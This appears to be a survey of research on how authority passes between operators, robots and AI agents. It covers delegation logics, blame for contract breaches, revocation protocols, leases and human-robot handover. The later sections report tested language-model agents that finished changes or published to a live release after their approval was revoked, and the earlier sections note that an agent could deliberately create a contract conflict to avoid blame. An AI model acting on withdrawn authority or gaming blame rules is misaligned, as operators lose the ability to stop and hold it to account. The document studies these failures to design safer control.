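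This is a good theoretical result, but it doesn't make checking fast. The published algorithm searches for the outcome of a transfer by going through the possible ways to distribute and set the variables one at a time. With four parties and 20 variables, there are 4²⁰ ways to distribute the variables and 2²⁰ ways to set them, or about 10¹⁸ combinations.

The basic logic also can't express clause 5 of the search contract, which lets the operator take control of a drone after a report. In DCL-PC, only the current holder of a variable can pass it on, so while drone A controls m, the operator can get it only if drone A gives it away. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the power over who controls what "second-order control", and in their logic it always belongs to the agent that can set the variable.

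They sketch a version that separates the two, with a second list of who may reassign each variable. An operator with that right over m can move m from drone A without the drone's cooperation. Until then, drone A can run its motor but can't hand control of it to drone B. This version is much closer to what a mission needs, but they prove no substantial results about it. The second list also stays fixed, so the operator couldn't pass the right to reassign m to a relief operator at the end of a shift.

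In DCL-PC, "control" means the ability to change a variable, not the right to change it. An agent that has given a variable away can no longer change it, so the logic can't represent a drone that keeps its motor running after losing the right to do so. Because no agent in DCL-PC can break a rule, none can be at fault.

### Who is to blame for a breach?

In the contract logic of Kharraz and colleagues, two parties act in step with each other and can break rules. The logic works on a record of what each party attempted at each step. An action succeeds only if both parties attempt it. When one party performs an action alone, such as charging, the other party "attempts" it by letting it happen. In the table, p is the party that the norm addresses.

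| Norm | Satisfied if | Who is to blame for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Oₚ(a): p must do a | both parties attempt a | p if it doesn't attempt a, and otherwise the other party |
| Fₚ(a): p must not do a | at least one party doesn't attempt a | p |
| Pₚ(a): p may do a | p doesn't attempt a, or both parties do | the other party |

Kharraz and colleagues distinguish passive from active blame. A party incurs passive blame by neglecting its own duty or by failing to help with the other party's duty. It incurs active blame by doing something forbidden. A forbidden action that the other party blocks does not count as a breach. If drone A tried to enter sector 4 and the operator's software stopped it, drone A would not have breached its contract.

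The full contract for the two factory robots repeats in rounds of charging, lifting a package once a robot detects it, and putting it on a shelf. The table traces the run in which one robot twice declines to lift. Robot 0 detects the package, so the lifting duty is O₀(lift) ▶ O₀(lift).

| Step | Robot 0 | Robot 1 | Effect on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | charges and lets robot 1 charge | charges and lets robot 0 charge | Both permissions are satisfied. |
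| 1 | detects a package | does nothing | The duty to lift applies from the next step. |
| 2 | tries to lift | does nothing | The first duty fails, and the reparation applies. |
| 3 | tries to lift | does nothing | The reparation fails, which breaches the contract. |

Robot 1 is to blame, although the lifting duty names robot 0. Robot 0 did its part at step 3, and the lift failed because robot 1 didn't help.

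Now suppose robot 0 gives up after robot 1 refuses to help at step 2, and neither robot acts at step 3. The blame then falls on robot 0 alone. Kharraz and colleagues reason that if the party named in a duty doesn't try, the other party has no reason to cooperate, since the duty will fail anyway. But to avoid blame, a robot with an unhelpful partner has to keep trying even when it's hopeless. Writing the reparation as O₁(lift) would put the burden on robot 1 instead, even when robot 0 had caused the first failure, because the operator ▶ depends only on whether a norm failed, not on whose fault it was.

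A successful reparation prevents a breach, but Kharraz and colleagues still count the failure it repairs. If robot 0 does nothing at step 2 while robot 1 tries to lift, and both lift at step 3, robot 0 gets a "mistake score" of one. An operator could use these scores to compare robots that have kept their contracts.

Nobody can be to blame for a satisfied contract, because blame implies a breach and no record can both satisfy and breach the same contract. Blame implies a breach because every rule for blame is the matching rule for a breach with further conditions added. Kharraz and colleagues prove that satisfaction and breach exclude each other by going through each way of building a contract from smaller ones.

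A contract can be breached when neither party is to blame. Suppose one clause requires drone A to fly home through sector 4 when it loses contact, and another forbids it to enter sector 4. Once drone A loses contact, it will breach the contract whatever it does. Kharraz and colleagues call two clauses conflicting if the contract is still undecided but every possible next step breaches it. Their rules assign no blame for a breach that results from a conflict or from a clause that nobody could ever satisfy. If a contract has no conflicts or impossible clauses, at least one party is to blame for every breach.

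The exemption for conflicts may be too generous. In one of the paper's examples, party 0 must do *a* at step 1, and party 1 must not do *c* at step 2. Party 0 must also do *b* at step 1, or else do *c* at step 2. If both parties do only *a* at step 1, the contract both requires and forbids *c* at step 2. A breach is then certain, and neither party is to blame under the rules. But party 0 never attempted *b*, which it was supposed to do and might have prevented the conflict. An agent that wanted to avoid blame could create such a conflict on purpose.

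A designer can look for these problems before the mission. Kharraz and colleagues translate a contract into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which one state represents a breach. A conflict appears as a state whose every exit leads to the breach state. The designer can also model each robot as a finite-state machine and combine both models with the contract's automaton. If the combination can't reach the breach state, robots that behave as modeled will never breach the contract. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the contract if the clauses depend on patterns of earlier events.

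The logic allows only two parties, so it cannot represent the others in the search mission. It also assigns blame based only on what caused a breach, so a robot that refuses to lift and a robot with a broken arm receive the same blame if neither attempts the lift.

### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

Neither of these logics describes a supervisor who lets agents act alone and later stops them. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* models this with a supervisor, several agents and an orchestrator, a program that every committed change must pass through. The supervisor keeps a "desk", a record of which agents have autonomy and of the last joint result the supervisor signed. An agent with autonomy can commit its own work alone if the result stays within a fixed limit called the guardrail. An agent without autonomy can prepare work in private but can't commit it alone.

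Granting autonomy takes a joint step. The supervisor and all the agents must agree to it, the new joint result must match the record that the supervisor signs, and it must stay within the guardrail. Only two kinds of change can happen between joint steps:

- An agent with autonomy commits its own work, which doesn't affect the desk.
- The supervisor changes the desk alone. This change may remove autonomy but not add any, and it must leave the signed record as it was.

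Neither kind of change gives any agent more autonomy, so no sequence of them can either. The asymmetry is therefore part of the rules, and the proof shows that agents can't get around it by combining permitted changes. The proof was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

In the paper's example, two agents share a budget of 10, and the supervisor signs only records that show total spending of at most 5. In a joint step, the first agent spends 2 and the second gains autonomy. The second agent then spends 6 alone. The orchestrator allows this without asking the supervisor because the total of 8 is within the budget. The supervisor then withdraws all autonomy. The signed record still shows spending of 2, although the agents have spent 8, a total the supervisor would have refused to sign.

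The withdrawal doesn't undo the spending, and neither agent can now commit anything alone. A joint step would need the supervisor to sign the total, which would be at least 8 because the agents in the example never reduce their spending, and the supervisor's rule forbids signing that much. The budget is safe, but the team can never spend the remaining 2.

In the theorem, the signing rule is an arbitrary relation H between the old desk and the new one, and every withdrawal must satisfy it. In the example, H accepts any desk whose record shows at most 5, and the record still showed 2, so H accepted the withdrawal. Suppose a programmer also made H reject any desk whose record hasn't changed, to prevent duplicate signatures. A withdrawal has to leave the record unchanged, so H would reject every withdrawal. The supervisor couldn't use a joint step instead, because the total is already too high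 to sign. A rule unrelated to autonomy would therefore make the second agent's autonomy permanent.

To guarantee revocation, a designer therefore has to prove that H(d, d′) holds for every desk d that the team can reach and every desk d′ that removes autonomy, adds none and keeps the same signed record. Unlike the modified rule, the original budget rule meets this condition, because a withdrawal only repeats a record that was already low enough to sign.

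The safety theorem does not reveal the difference, because it guarantees that spending stays within the budget for any rule H, including one that refuses every change to the desk. Even when the extra condition holds, the proof shows only that a withdrawal is possible from any point, without setting a deadline for it.

### What the proofs take for granted

All three proofs are about models, which can contain errors that the proofs don't expose. In DCL-PC every variable belongs to some agent, so the agents together can bring about any consistent combination of values. If a designer adds the variable "battery above 25%" and assigns it to drone A, the logic implies that drone A can recharge in mid-air at will. Van der Hoek and colleagues suggest allowing variables that no agent controls, which would fix this error if the designer noticed it. The budget proof covers only spending that passes through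 the orchestrator, so an agent with its own payment card could exceed the budget without contradicting the theorem.

The assumptions can also contradict each other. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* gives the example of assuming both that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority and that the interface lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. In classical logic, contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so a designer who assumed both could "prove" that the system was safe.

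To assign blame, the parties need a record of attempts as well as results. Suppose drone A must report regularly, but the operator has heard nothing from it for 30 seconds. The operator is to blame if drone A sent its reports while the operator's receiver was off, and drone A is to blame if it sent nothing. The operator's log is the same in both cases. Only drone A's log could distinguish them, but drone A is a party to the dispute, and a faulty or hijacked drone could record reports that it never sent.

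The logics treat each transfer as instantaneous, and DCL-PC also assumes that nobody changes a variable during a series of transfers. Van der Hoek and colleagues give an example with a server and two clients, which could represent a traffic controller and two drones that share a narrow corridor. p₁ would then mean that drone 1 is in the corridor, and p₂ that drone 2 is. The controller must be able to prevent both drones from being there at once, and the drones must be able to keep at least one there. The controller holds p₁ and drone 2 holds p₂. To swap, the controller gives p₁ to drone 1, and then drone 2 gives p₂ to the controller. Both guarantees hold after any number of complete swaps.

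Between the two transfers, however, the drones hold both variables, and the controller can't keep either drone out of the corridor. If drone 2 gave up p₂ first, the controller would briefly hold both variables and could still prevent a collision, but the drones couldn't guarantee that the corridor would stay in use. Both orders give the same guarantees once the swap is complete, so a proof about complete swaps doesn't show which order is safer. Over a slow radio link, the unsafe gap could last several seconds.

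## Does an agent stop acting once its authority is withdrawn?

Revoking an agent's authority changes what it may do from then on, but doesn't undo what it has already started, such as a command that drone A has sent to the ground robot.

A software agent whose authority is withdrawn can leave behind queued messages, jobs scheduled for the night, access credentials it has passed to other programs and reservations at outside services. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that revocation can block a request only before the agent sends it. After that, only the service that received the request can stop its effect, and nobody can recall information that has already reached its recipient.

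Sometimes nobody knows how far an operation got. Suppose an agent may buy one item, the order times out, and the owner then revokes the agent's authority. The revocation prevents a second attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first order went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend counting the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building AI agents and found none in which pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably stopped its effects. Some tools finished their work after the framework had reported that the run was over.

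### Revocation through a delegation chain

An agent that delegates part of its authority creates a chain of delegations. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation as a contractual term with its own conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", and requires the scope to narrow at each step. This limits what agents lower in the chain can do, but they may still have authority after someone withdraws a delegation above them.

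If a delegation in a simple chain is withdrawn, every agent below that point should lose its authority. However, an agent can have several independent sources of authority. Suppose an operator authorises two drones, A and B, and each drone separately authorises a ground robot to search a building. If drone A withdraws its delegation, the robot can still search the building under drone B's delegation.

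Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases. They draw delegations as a graph G, in which each link e goes from the agent that delegates to the one that receives. reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to an original source. The agents that should lose authority when someone revokes e are

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that had a path to a source before the revocation but not after it. The table compares this rule with a simple cascade, which revokes everything below the broken link.

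| Revoked link | Who should lose authority | Who loses it in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| drone A → robot | nobody | robot, crawler |
| drone B → robot | nobody | robot, crawler |
| both of these at once | robot, crawler | robot, crawler |
| operator → drone A | drone A | drone A, robot, crawler |

A program can easily mishandle two simultaneous revocations by evaluating each one separately on the original graph. It then calculates that neither affects any other agent, and leaves the robot and the crawler with authority that no longer has a source. A cascade can also revoke too little if it is confined to the operator's own records. If the robot's only authority came from drone A and the crawler belonged to another organisation, such a cascade would miss the crawler.

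Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded runs of agent workflows. In 320 cases, cascading revocation would have cut off a shared agent that still had another source of authority, and their rule preserved the agent's authority in all of them. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, repeated 20 times each, so the 320 cases aren't independent.

The rule assumes that authority from any one source is enough. If the robot needed approval from both drones, it should lose its authority when either withdraws approval. Liu and colleagues also don't describe how agents learn of a revocation, and their rule doesn't stop messages that an agent sent while it still had authority.

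### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang (2026) address those leftover messages in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They call an original source of authority a root. They define root-scoped quiescence as the state in which no listed service can accept a new effect under a withdrawn root, and the services have accounted for everything they accepted earlier that was still open.

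The paper begins with a counterexample to simpler methods. A remote worker program may act for two separate roots, R₁ and R₂. Under R₁, an agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation at an outside service. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker can use it to complete the reserved transaction. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop legitimate work for R₂. Leaving the worker running would let it keep using R₁'s authority.

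Zhu and Wang's protocol first records a cut, an entry in a durable ledger that retires the current version of the root's authority. After the cut, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge authority under that version. However, services that already hold work under it may not know about the cut yet. For example, a door controller might take three seconds to learn that the operator has cut drone A's authority. Each service must therefore also install a fence, a local barrier after which it refuses every request under the retired authority.

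| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40:00 | The ledger records the cut. | Drone A can't delegate any more authority. |
| 13:40:01 | An old command from drone A reaches the door controller. | The controller accepts it and later issues a receipt. |
| 13:40:03 | The controller installs its fence. | The old authority no longer works at this door. |
| 13:40:04 | Another old command arrives. | The controller refuses it. |

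The controller decides by the order of events in its own log. It never has to compare its clock with the ledger's.

For each piece of work a shared worker does, the system records the smallest sets of roots that would be enough to authorise it. If R₁'s authority is withdrawn and the recorded sets are {R₁} and {R₂}, the work can continue under R₂, because either root is enough. If the only set is {R₁, R₂}, the work needs both roots and has to stop. Even when R₂ is enough, the system must explicitly rebind the work by authorising the same remaining operation again under R₂ in a single indivisible step.

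Messages between services can escape all of these checks. One service may report that it has nothing to send, and then send a message. Another may report that it has received nothing, and then receive that message. Both reports were true, but the message was missing from each. Zhu and Wang therefore give every transfer a unique identifier and freeze the list T of old transfers at the cut. The services' records must then satisfy

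sent transfers = T = settled transfers

A transfer is settled when the receiver accepts it, a fence rejects it or an enforced deadline expires. The check compares message identifiers because a simple count could stay the same if one message were lost and another duplicated.

A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. QUIESCENT means that all required fences are in place and all old work and transfers are accounted for. NOT-QUIESCENT means that the verifier has found something still open, such as an unsettled transfer. INDETERMINATE means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a service can't report its state. The verifier never gives a QUIESCENT verdict just because it has waited long enough for a missing reply.

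Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly returns QUIESCENT if nine assumptions hold. The hardest to meet in practice is probably that the list of services is complete, since the proof doesn't cover effects that bypass every listed service.

An implementation behaved as specified in all 17 scripted test cases, seven of which checked whether a late effect could get through.

| What had happened before the late effect | Tests | Result |
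|---|---|---|
| The worker had acknowledged a cancellation. | 2 | accepted both times |
| The ledger had recorded a cut, but the service had no fence. | 1 | accepted |
| There was a cut and a fence. | 2 | refused both times |
| There was a cut and a fence, and the system had restarted. | 1 | refused |
| There was a cut and a fence, but one process had started before the cut. | 1 | refused |

The fence blocked an effect that the cut alone had let through. In another case, the service accepted one effect before the cut and one between the cut and the fence, and the verifier returned QUIESCENT only after both had receipts. The worker was a real separate process, but its effects were harmless records on one computer, and no outside service was involved. The tests therefore show that the program follows its design, but they do not show whether commercial services would provide the fences and receipts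 it needs.

A QUIESCENT certificate doesn't mean that every program is idle, that the task is finished, that anyone has reversed earlier effects or, most importantly for a drone, that physical motion has ceased. Zhu and Wang count an effect as accepted once it can proceed without another permission check. If drone A's flight controller accepts a command to fly to the far end of the sector just before its fence goes up, the controller can issue a receipt, and the certificate can be valid while the drone flies another 500 metres.

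A designer could shorten the distance a drone flies after its authority is revoked by requiring a new permission check for each short stretch of flight. But the controller can't refuse every motor command once the revocation takes effect, because the drone would fall. Rebinding can't authorize the landing, because it only continues the same operation, and landing is a different operation from searching. The contract therefore has to grant authority to land separately, in advance, and from a source the revocation doesn't affect.

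### Checking authority at the last moment

A fence works only if the service can determine whether a request still has authority. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out what the service should check. Under commit-time authorization, the service checks the request at the last point where it can still withhold the effect, and the check and the effect happen in one indivisible step. The request needs at least one complete justification, which has up to five parts. The right-hand column shows how these parts might apply if drone A were to drop medical supplies.

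| Part | What must be true | Supply drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect. | The operator has approved dropping package 7 at point P. |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold. | The map of the drop zone is still the version that the operator saw. |
| Dependency | Required earlier steps are complete. | The ground robot has cleared the zone. |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect. | The drop command names package 7 and point P. |
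| Eligibility | The path to the effect is still open. | The operator hasn't cancelled this part of the plan. |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding, while a policy can omit the other parts if they don't apply.

A single justification must meet all the conditions for an action. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to update a support ticket. The owner gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. The ticket then changed to version 8, and the owner gave approval 4 for that version but later revoked it. Approval 3 is still live but out of date, so neither approval justifies the update.

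A program that checks the parts separately finds a live grant in approval 3 and a current premise in approval 4, so it accepts the update even though the owner has no live approval for changing version 8. It should check that a single justification is valid in every part (∃ J ∀ part), but it checks only that each part is valid in some justification (∀ part ∃ J). Commit-time authorization prevents this mistake by requiring every claim to be labeled with its justification. This combination of approvals occurs only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so it is unclear how common it is in practice.

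However, approvals that don't match the executed action are well documented. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about now-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did, such as running a command on a different machine from the approved one. Checking again later wouldn't fix these 12 unless the check also compared the exact action with the approval. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across the industry.

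### Do AI agents notice that they have lost authority?

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop on their own. Five language models worked through 18 service tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task without authority when the service itself didn't check for it.

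| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs that used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

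Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests.

When the agents received no signal, some failures were unavoidable because they could not see that the owner had withdrawn approval. But they could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools, and GPT still went ahead in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine.

Notices worked much better than the status tool for every model except GPT, which nearly always used the tool. For a team of robots, this suggests sending out revocations instead of expecting each robot to check whether it still has authority. But a notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model prepared and made the change in one step, before the notice could reach it.

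The usual measures of success can hide these failures. In a separate test on three retail tasks, the owner revoked the agent's authority just before its first change. When the service did not check for authority, GPT, Gemma, Sonnet and Fable made the changes anyway in every run. The benchmark's official scorer still gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

In the coding tests, the models had to fix two bugs in a Python library and then publish the fixes. In some runs, the owner silently revoked the approval for publishing to the live version. GPT, Sonnet and Fable still published to it in all 12 of their runs where the release service didn't check the approval. When the service did check, they never published to the live version. In 11 of those runs they followed their instructions for losing the approval and published to a separately approved test version, and in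 the other they stopped. None of them checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so we can't conclude much about revocation from their results.

Santos-Grueiro's checking program, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check. On average it added less than a millisecond to a complete operation, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The program it was compared with already enforced the same policy at the last moment, so these figures measure the time added by CommitGate's own evidence format, not the full time a last-moment authority check takes.

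When one service keeps the approvals and another carries out the effect, they can't check the approval and act on it in one step. The approval service instead issues a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact effect that expires after a set time. The effect can still happen after the approval is revoked, but only until the reservation expires. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the effect can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued.

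A shorter time limit, τ, reduces late effects but can also block legitimate ones. When 16 programs worked on separate targets at once, about 96% of their requests finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300.

### When drone A never receives the revocation

Suppose the operator sends drone A a revocation at 13:40:00, but a hill blocks the signal. Drone A's flight controller therefore doesn't install a fence, and its stored copy of the approval still looks valid. Without a report from the controller, the operator's verifier can't return QUIESCENT. The operator can resend the revocation, but if no reply comes, drone A may have missed the message or its reply may have been lost.

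Clause 2 of the search contract ends drone A's authority after 30 seconds of radio silence. The clause helps only if drone A measures the silence itself and the whole link fails. If the revocation is lost but a routine weather report gets through at 13:40:05, the silence counter returns to zero and drone A could keep flying until 14:00.

A lease avoids this problem because it is authority that lapses unless someone renews it. Other messages, such as weather reports, don't count as renewals. Suppose the operator's console renews drone A's lease every 10 seconds and each renewal lasts 35 seconds. To withdraw authority, the operator tells the console to stop renewing. If the last renewal went out no later than 13:40:00, the lease ends by 13:40:35, give or take the error in drone A's clock. At 15 metres per second, the drone can cover at most 525 metres in those 35 seconds.

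A lost revocation therefore leaves the drone with authority it shouldn't have, while a lost lease renewal can take away authority it should have. With a lease, the operator also doesn't need a reply to know that the authority has ended, as long as drone A's clock works and its software enforces the expiry. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence on similar conditions, including a trusted time source and a known limit on clock error.

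A longer lease is less likely to lapse by accident, but it lets the drone fly further after the operator withdraws its authority. If the radio loses one renewal in ten at random, a 35-second lease lapses by accident when three renewals in a row fail. The chance of this during an hour's flight is about 28%. With a 65-second lease, six renewals in a row would have to fail, and the chance falls to about 1 in 3,000, but drone A could then fly 975 metres after the withdrawal. In hilly country, losses come in clusters, so accidental lapses would probably be more common than these figures suggest.

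Each renewal should also state when it expires. Otherwise, a radio relay that delays a renewal by 20 seconds would extend drone A's authority by 20 seconds. If drone A delegates to the ground robot, the robot's lease should end no later than drone A's. This applies Ibrahim and Li's narrowing rule to time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing such limits in a device's hardware, so that the device loses its authority even when it is out of contact.

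### Outsiders who have not heard

Drone A's owner may be legally bound by what the drone does after its authority has ended. Lawyers distinguish an agent's actual authority, which comes from the principal (the party it acts for), from its apparent authority, which rests on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Blycha and colleagues explain that under common law, revocation ends actual authority but doesn't by itself end apparent authority. The principal remains bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the revocation. They cite the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still bound to a trader who didn't know about the insanity.

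*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that managing apparent authority is the principal's responsibility, so the principal bears the risk. If outsiders had to bear that risk, they might refuse to deal with agents.

Chinese law has a similar rule. *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, includes a case about a salesperson who carried blank contracts with the company's official seal. The company dismissed the salesperson and announced this in an internal email, but didn't recover the contracts. A customer checked that the seal was genuine and signed one. The study's reference answer is that the contract binds the company, because Article 172 of China's Civil Code protects someone who had reason to believe that the agent had authority. A customer who had received and understood notice of the dismissal would have a weaker case.

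The stamped contracts are much like digital credentials that nobody has cancelled. Suppose a private charging station has served drone A all week. The operator revokes drone A's authority at 13:40, and the drone lands there to charge at 13:50. If nobody has told the station about the revocation, the operator's organisation may still have to pay for the charge.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges that it's uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI agents. It recommends giving outsiders a way to verify an agent's authority, so that they rely less on appearances. Blycha and colleagues would also put an expiry time on each credential, so that an outsider who hasn't received the revocation can rely on the credential only until it expires. A contract with the charging station could require it to check drone A's credential before each charge, and could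 count a recorded revocation as notice. Without such a contract, legislation determines whether an entry in a register counts as notice to an outsider.

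## When should control pass between people and machines?

An operator who withdraws drone A's authority at 13:40 has to put someone else in control, because the drone is still in the air. Such a handover is difficult because the party losing control is often the one failing, and it may hand over late or describe the situation wrongly. The party gaining control may also be unprepared. An operator who has been watching drone B for ten minutes may not know how fast drone A is flying or what it was trying to avoid.

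*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) lists several ways control can change hands unexpectedly. A person may take over because the machine seems to have a fault, or for reasons of their own. A machine may take over because the person is about to hit an obstacle, or because the radio link has failed. Sometimes nobody has control, for example when an autopilot disconnects itself and the crew don't notice.

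### Sharing authority over a robot's steering

Mercier and colleagues designed a program that runs on the robot, detects conflicts over control and tries to resolve them. They use the word "resource" for anything a plan depends on, which can be a physical part, such as the battery or the steering, but also a task, a goal, a constraint or a piece of information. The program turns the robot's plan into a graph whose arrows mean "A needs B". For a robot driving to a waypoint, the goal needs a navigation task, which needs energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. If one of these disappears, the arrows show what else will fail.

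This framework defines authority separately for each resource and each pair of agents. An agent with access may include the resource in its plans. An agent with preemption may take the resource from the other agent whenever necessary. An agent with a control guarantee can't lose the resource to the other agent. The table shows the possible relationships for steering, leaving out those that only swap the two agents.

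| Robot | Operator | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| no access | preemption and guarantee | Only the operator can steer. |
| access | preemption and guarantee | The robot can steer until the operator takes over. |
| preemption | preemption | Each can take the steering from the other at any time. |
| access and guarantee | access and guarantee | Each has to wait until the other releases the steering. |

Any increase in one agent's authority reduces the other's. For instance, the robot can get a guarantee only if the operator loses preemption. Mercier and colleagues warn that if both have preemption, control could pass back and forth indefinitely. Unlike the basic transfer logic of van der Hoek and colleagues, the scheme can express clause 5 of the search contract, which gives the operator preemption over drone B once there is a report on it.

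The program models each resource as a Petri net and detects a conflict when the net reaches a state that should never occur. A "destruction" conflict means that a plan is using something that no longer exists, such as a failed battery. In a "preemption" conflict, two users hold a resource they can't share.

In one of the paper's examples, the robot is driving to its waypoint when the operator moves the joystick, so the steering has two users. The operator has preemption and the robot has only access, so the operator's use takes priority. The robot's old plan no longer works, so the program calls the robot's planner to find a new one that serves both parties' goals without changing anyone's authority. If no such plan exists, the planner may also change the authority relationships. If that fails too, the planner drops one or more goals.

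The operator then steers too close to an obstacle. The safe distance disappears, which is a destruction conflict, so the program returns the steering to the robot. It first gives the robot preemption and then takes it from the operator. Between these steps both have preemption, the relationship that Mercier and colleagues consider dangerous. This hardly matters if one program makes both changes at once, but it could if the robot and the operator's console kept separate copies of the relationship.

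### Two experiments with a failing battery

Mercier and colleagues first tested what happens without such a program. Fourteen people each steered a ground robot by remote control to identify targets. While they were concentrating on a target, a hidden experimenter simulated a battery failure, and the robot started to drive back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared in green. An eye tracker recorded where each person looked.

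Ten of the 14 participants never understood what was happening and kept working on the target while the robot headed for base. For nine of them, the conflict lasted 50 seconds. The four who did understand took between 6 and 35 seconds.

Of the ten people who did not understand, seven had looked at one or more of the alarms, and two of these had looked at both "supervised" and "Return to base". But all four people who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other alarm, which none of the ten had done. People seem to have needed to see why the robot had changed its behaviour as well as that it had changed. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who already suspects a fault is more likely to check the battery.

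The second experiment repeated the scenario with 12 people and the conflict program. When the eye tracker showed that the operator had missed the alarms, the program replaced the video for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". All 12 people then looked at all three alarms, and ten gave up control immediately. The other two kept control for 26 and 50 seconds. They said they had understood the message but wanted to stay near the targets because they thought the battery would last long enough.

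The improvement from 4 of 14 people to 12 of 12 is unlikely to be due to chance, although the two groups took part in separate experiments. The message both interrupted the operators and told them the reason, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also tested only one of the program's possible responses. Mercier and colleagues left open what should justify a change of authority and whether operators would accept a robot that takes control from them. The two people who held on had a real disagreement with the robot that more information would not have settled.

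### When is it worth waiting for a person?

An agent that is unsure can ask a person to decide, but the person may take a long time to answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, propose planning the whole exchange in advance as a "transfer-of-control strategy". This is a conditional sequence of actions. Some pass the decision to someone else or take it back, and others change what the agent has agreed with its teammates so that a delay does less harm. Their program chooses a strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for a series of choices with uncertain results.

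For example, drone A has photographed a shape that may be an injured person, and either the operator or the drone has to decide whether it should fly down for a closer look. On an invented scale, the operator's decision is worth 10 and the drone's own decision is worth 6. Each second of waiting subtracts 0.1, because drone B can't start the next strip until drone A has moved on. The operator answers after 5 seconds in 60% of cases, after 40 seconds in 20%, and after ten minutes in the remaining 20%.

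| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The drone decides at once. | 6.0 |
| The drone asks and waits for as long as it takes. | −3.1 |
| The drone asks, and decides alone after 10 seconds without an answer. | 7.7 |
| The drone asks, and decides alone after 45 seconds without an answer. | 7.2 |
| The drone asks, tells drone B after 10 seconds to start without it, and decides alone after 45 seconds. | 8.0 |

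The value of the 10-second strategy is 0.6 × (10 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 7.7. In the last row, changing the plan with drone B loses 0.5 but reduces the loss from waiting from 0.1 to 0.02 per second, so it is worth giving the operator more time. Always waiting for human approval is the worst strategy, even though the operator decides better than the drone, because the ten-minute delays lose so much value. But if the drone's own decision were worth 9, deciding at once would beat every other strategy in the table.

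These results depend on estimated numbers. Scerri and colleagues used their method in a real system that helped a research group with its daily activities, where mistakes were probably easy to correct. Mercier and colleagues doubt that this approach suits critical systems, because it is hard to validate how a learning agent will behave in unexpected situations. They also object that the person can intervene only when the agent asks. In the table, for example, the operator cannot take the decision from the drone.

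In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) recommend similar strategies for today's AI agents. Their example is a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment by itself but should ask before it cancels an important meeting. They want the models to include whether an action can be undone, whether a software tool might have unexpected effects, and whether the person is available.

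They also warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that asking is useless if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to decide. The value of the operator's decision therefore varies. If repeated requests reduced it from 10 to 5, asking and waiting for 10 seconds would be worth 4.7, and the drone would do better to decide alone. A designer who adds approval requests for safety could make each request less useful.

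### Taking control without consent

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine may have to take control without consent when there is no time to ask for it, as when a driver hasn't noticed that the car in front is braking hard. This conflicts with the usual principle of human-centred automation, which gives people final authority over machines. They reply that people have limited abilities and that authority comes with responsibility. A driver who keeps all the authority may also get the blame for an accident that happened too fast for anyone to prevent.

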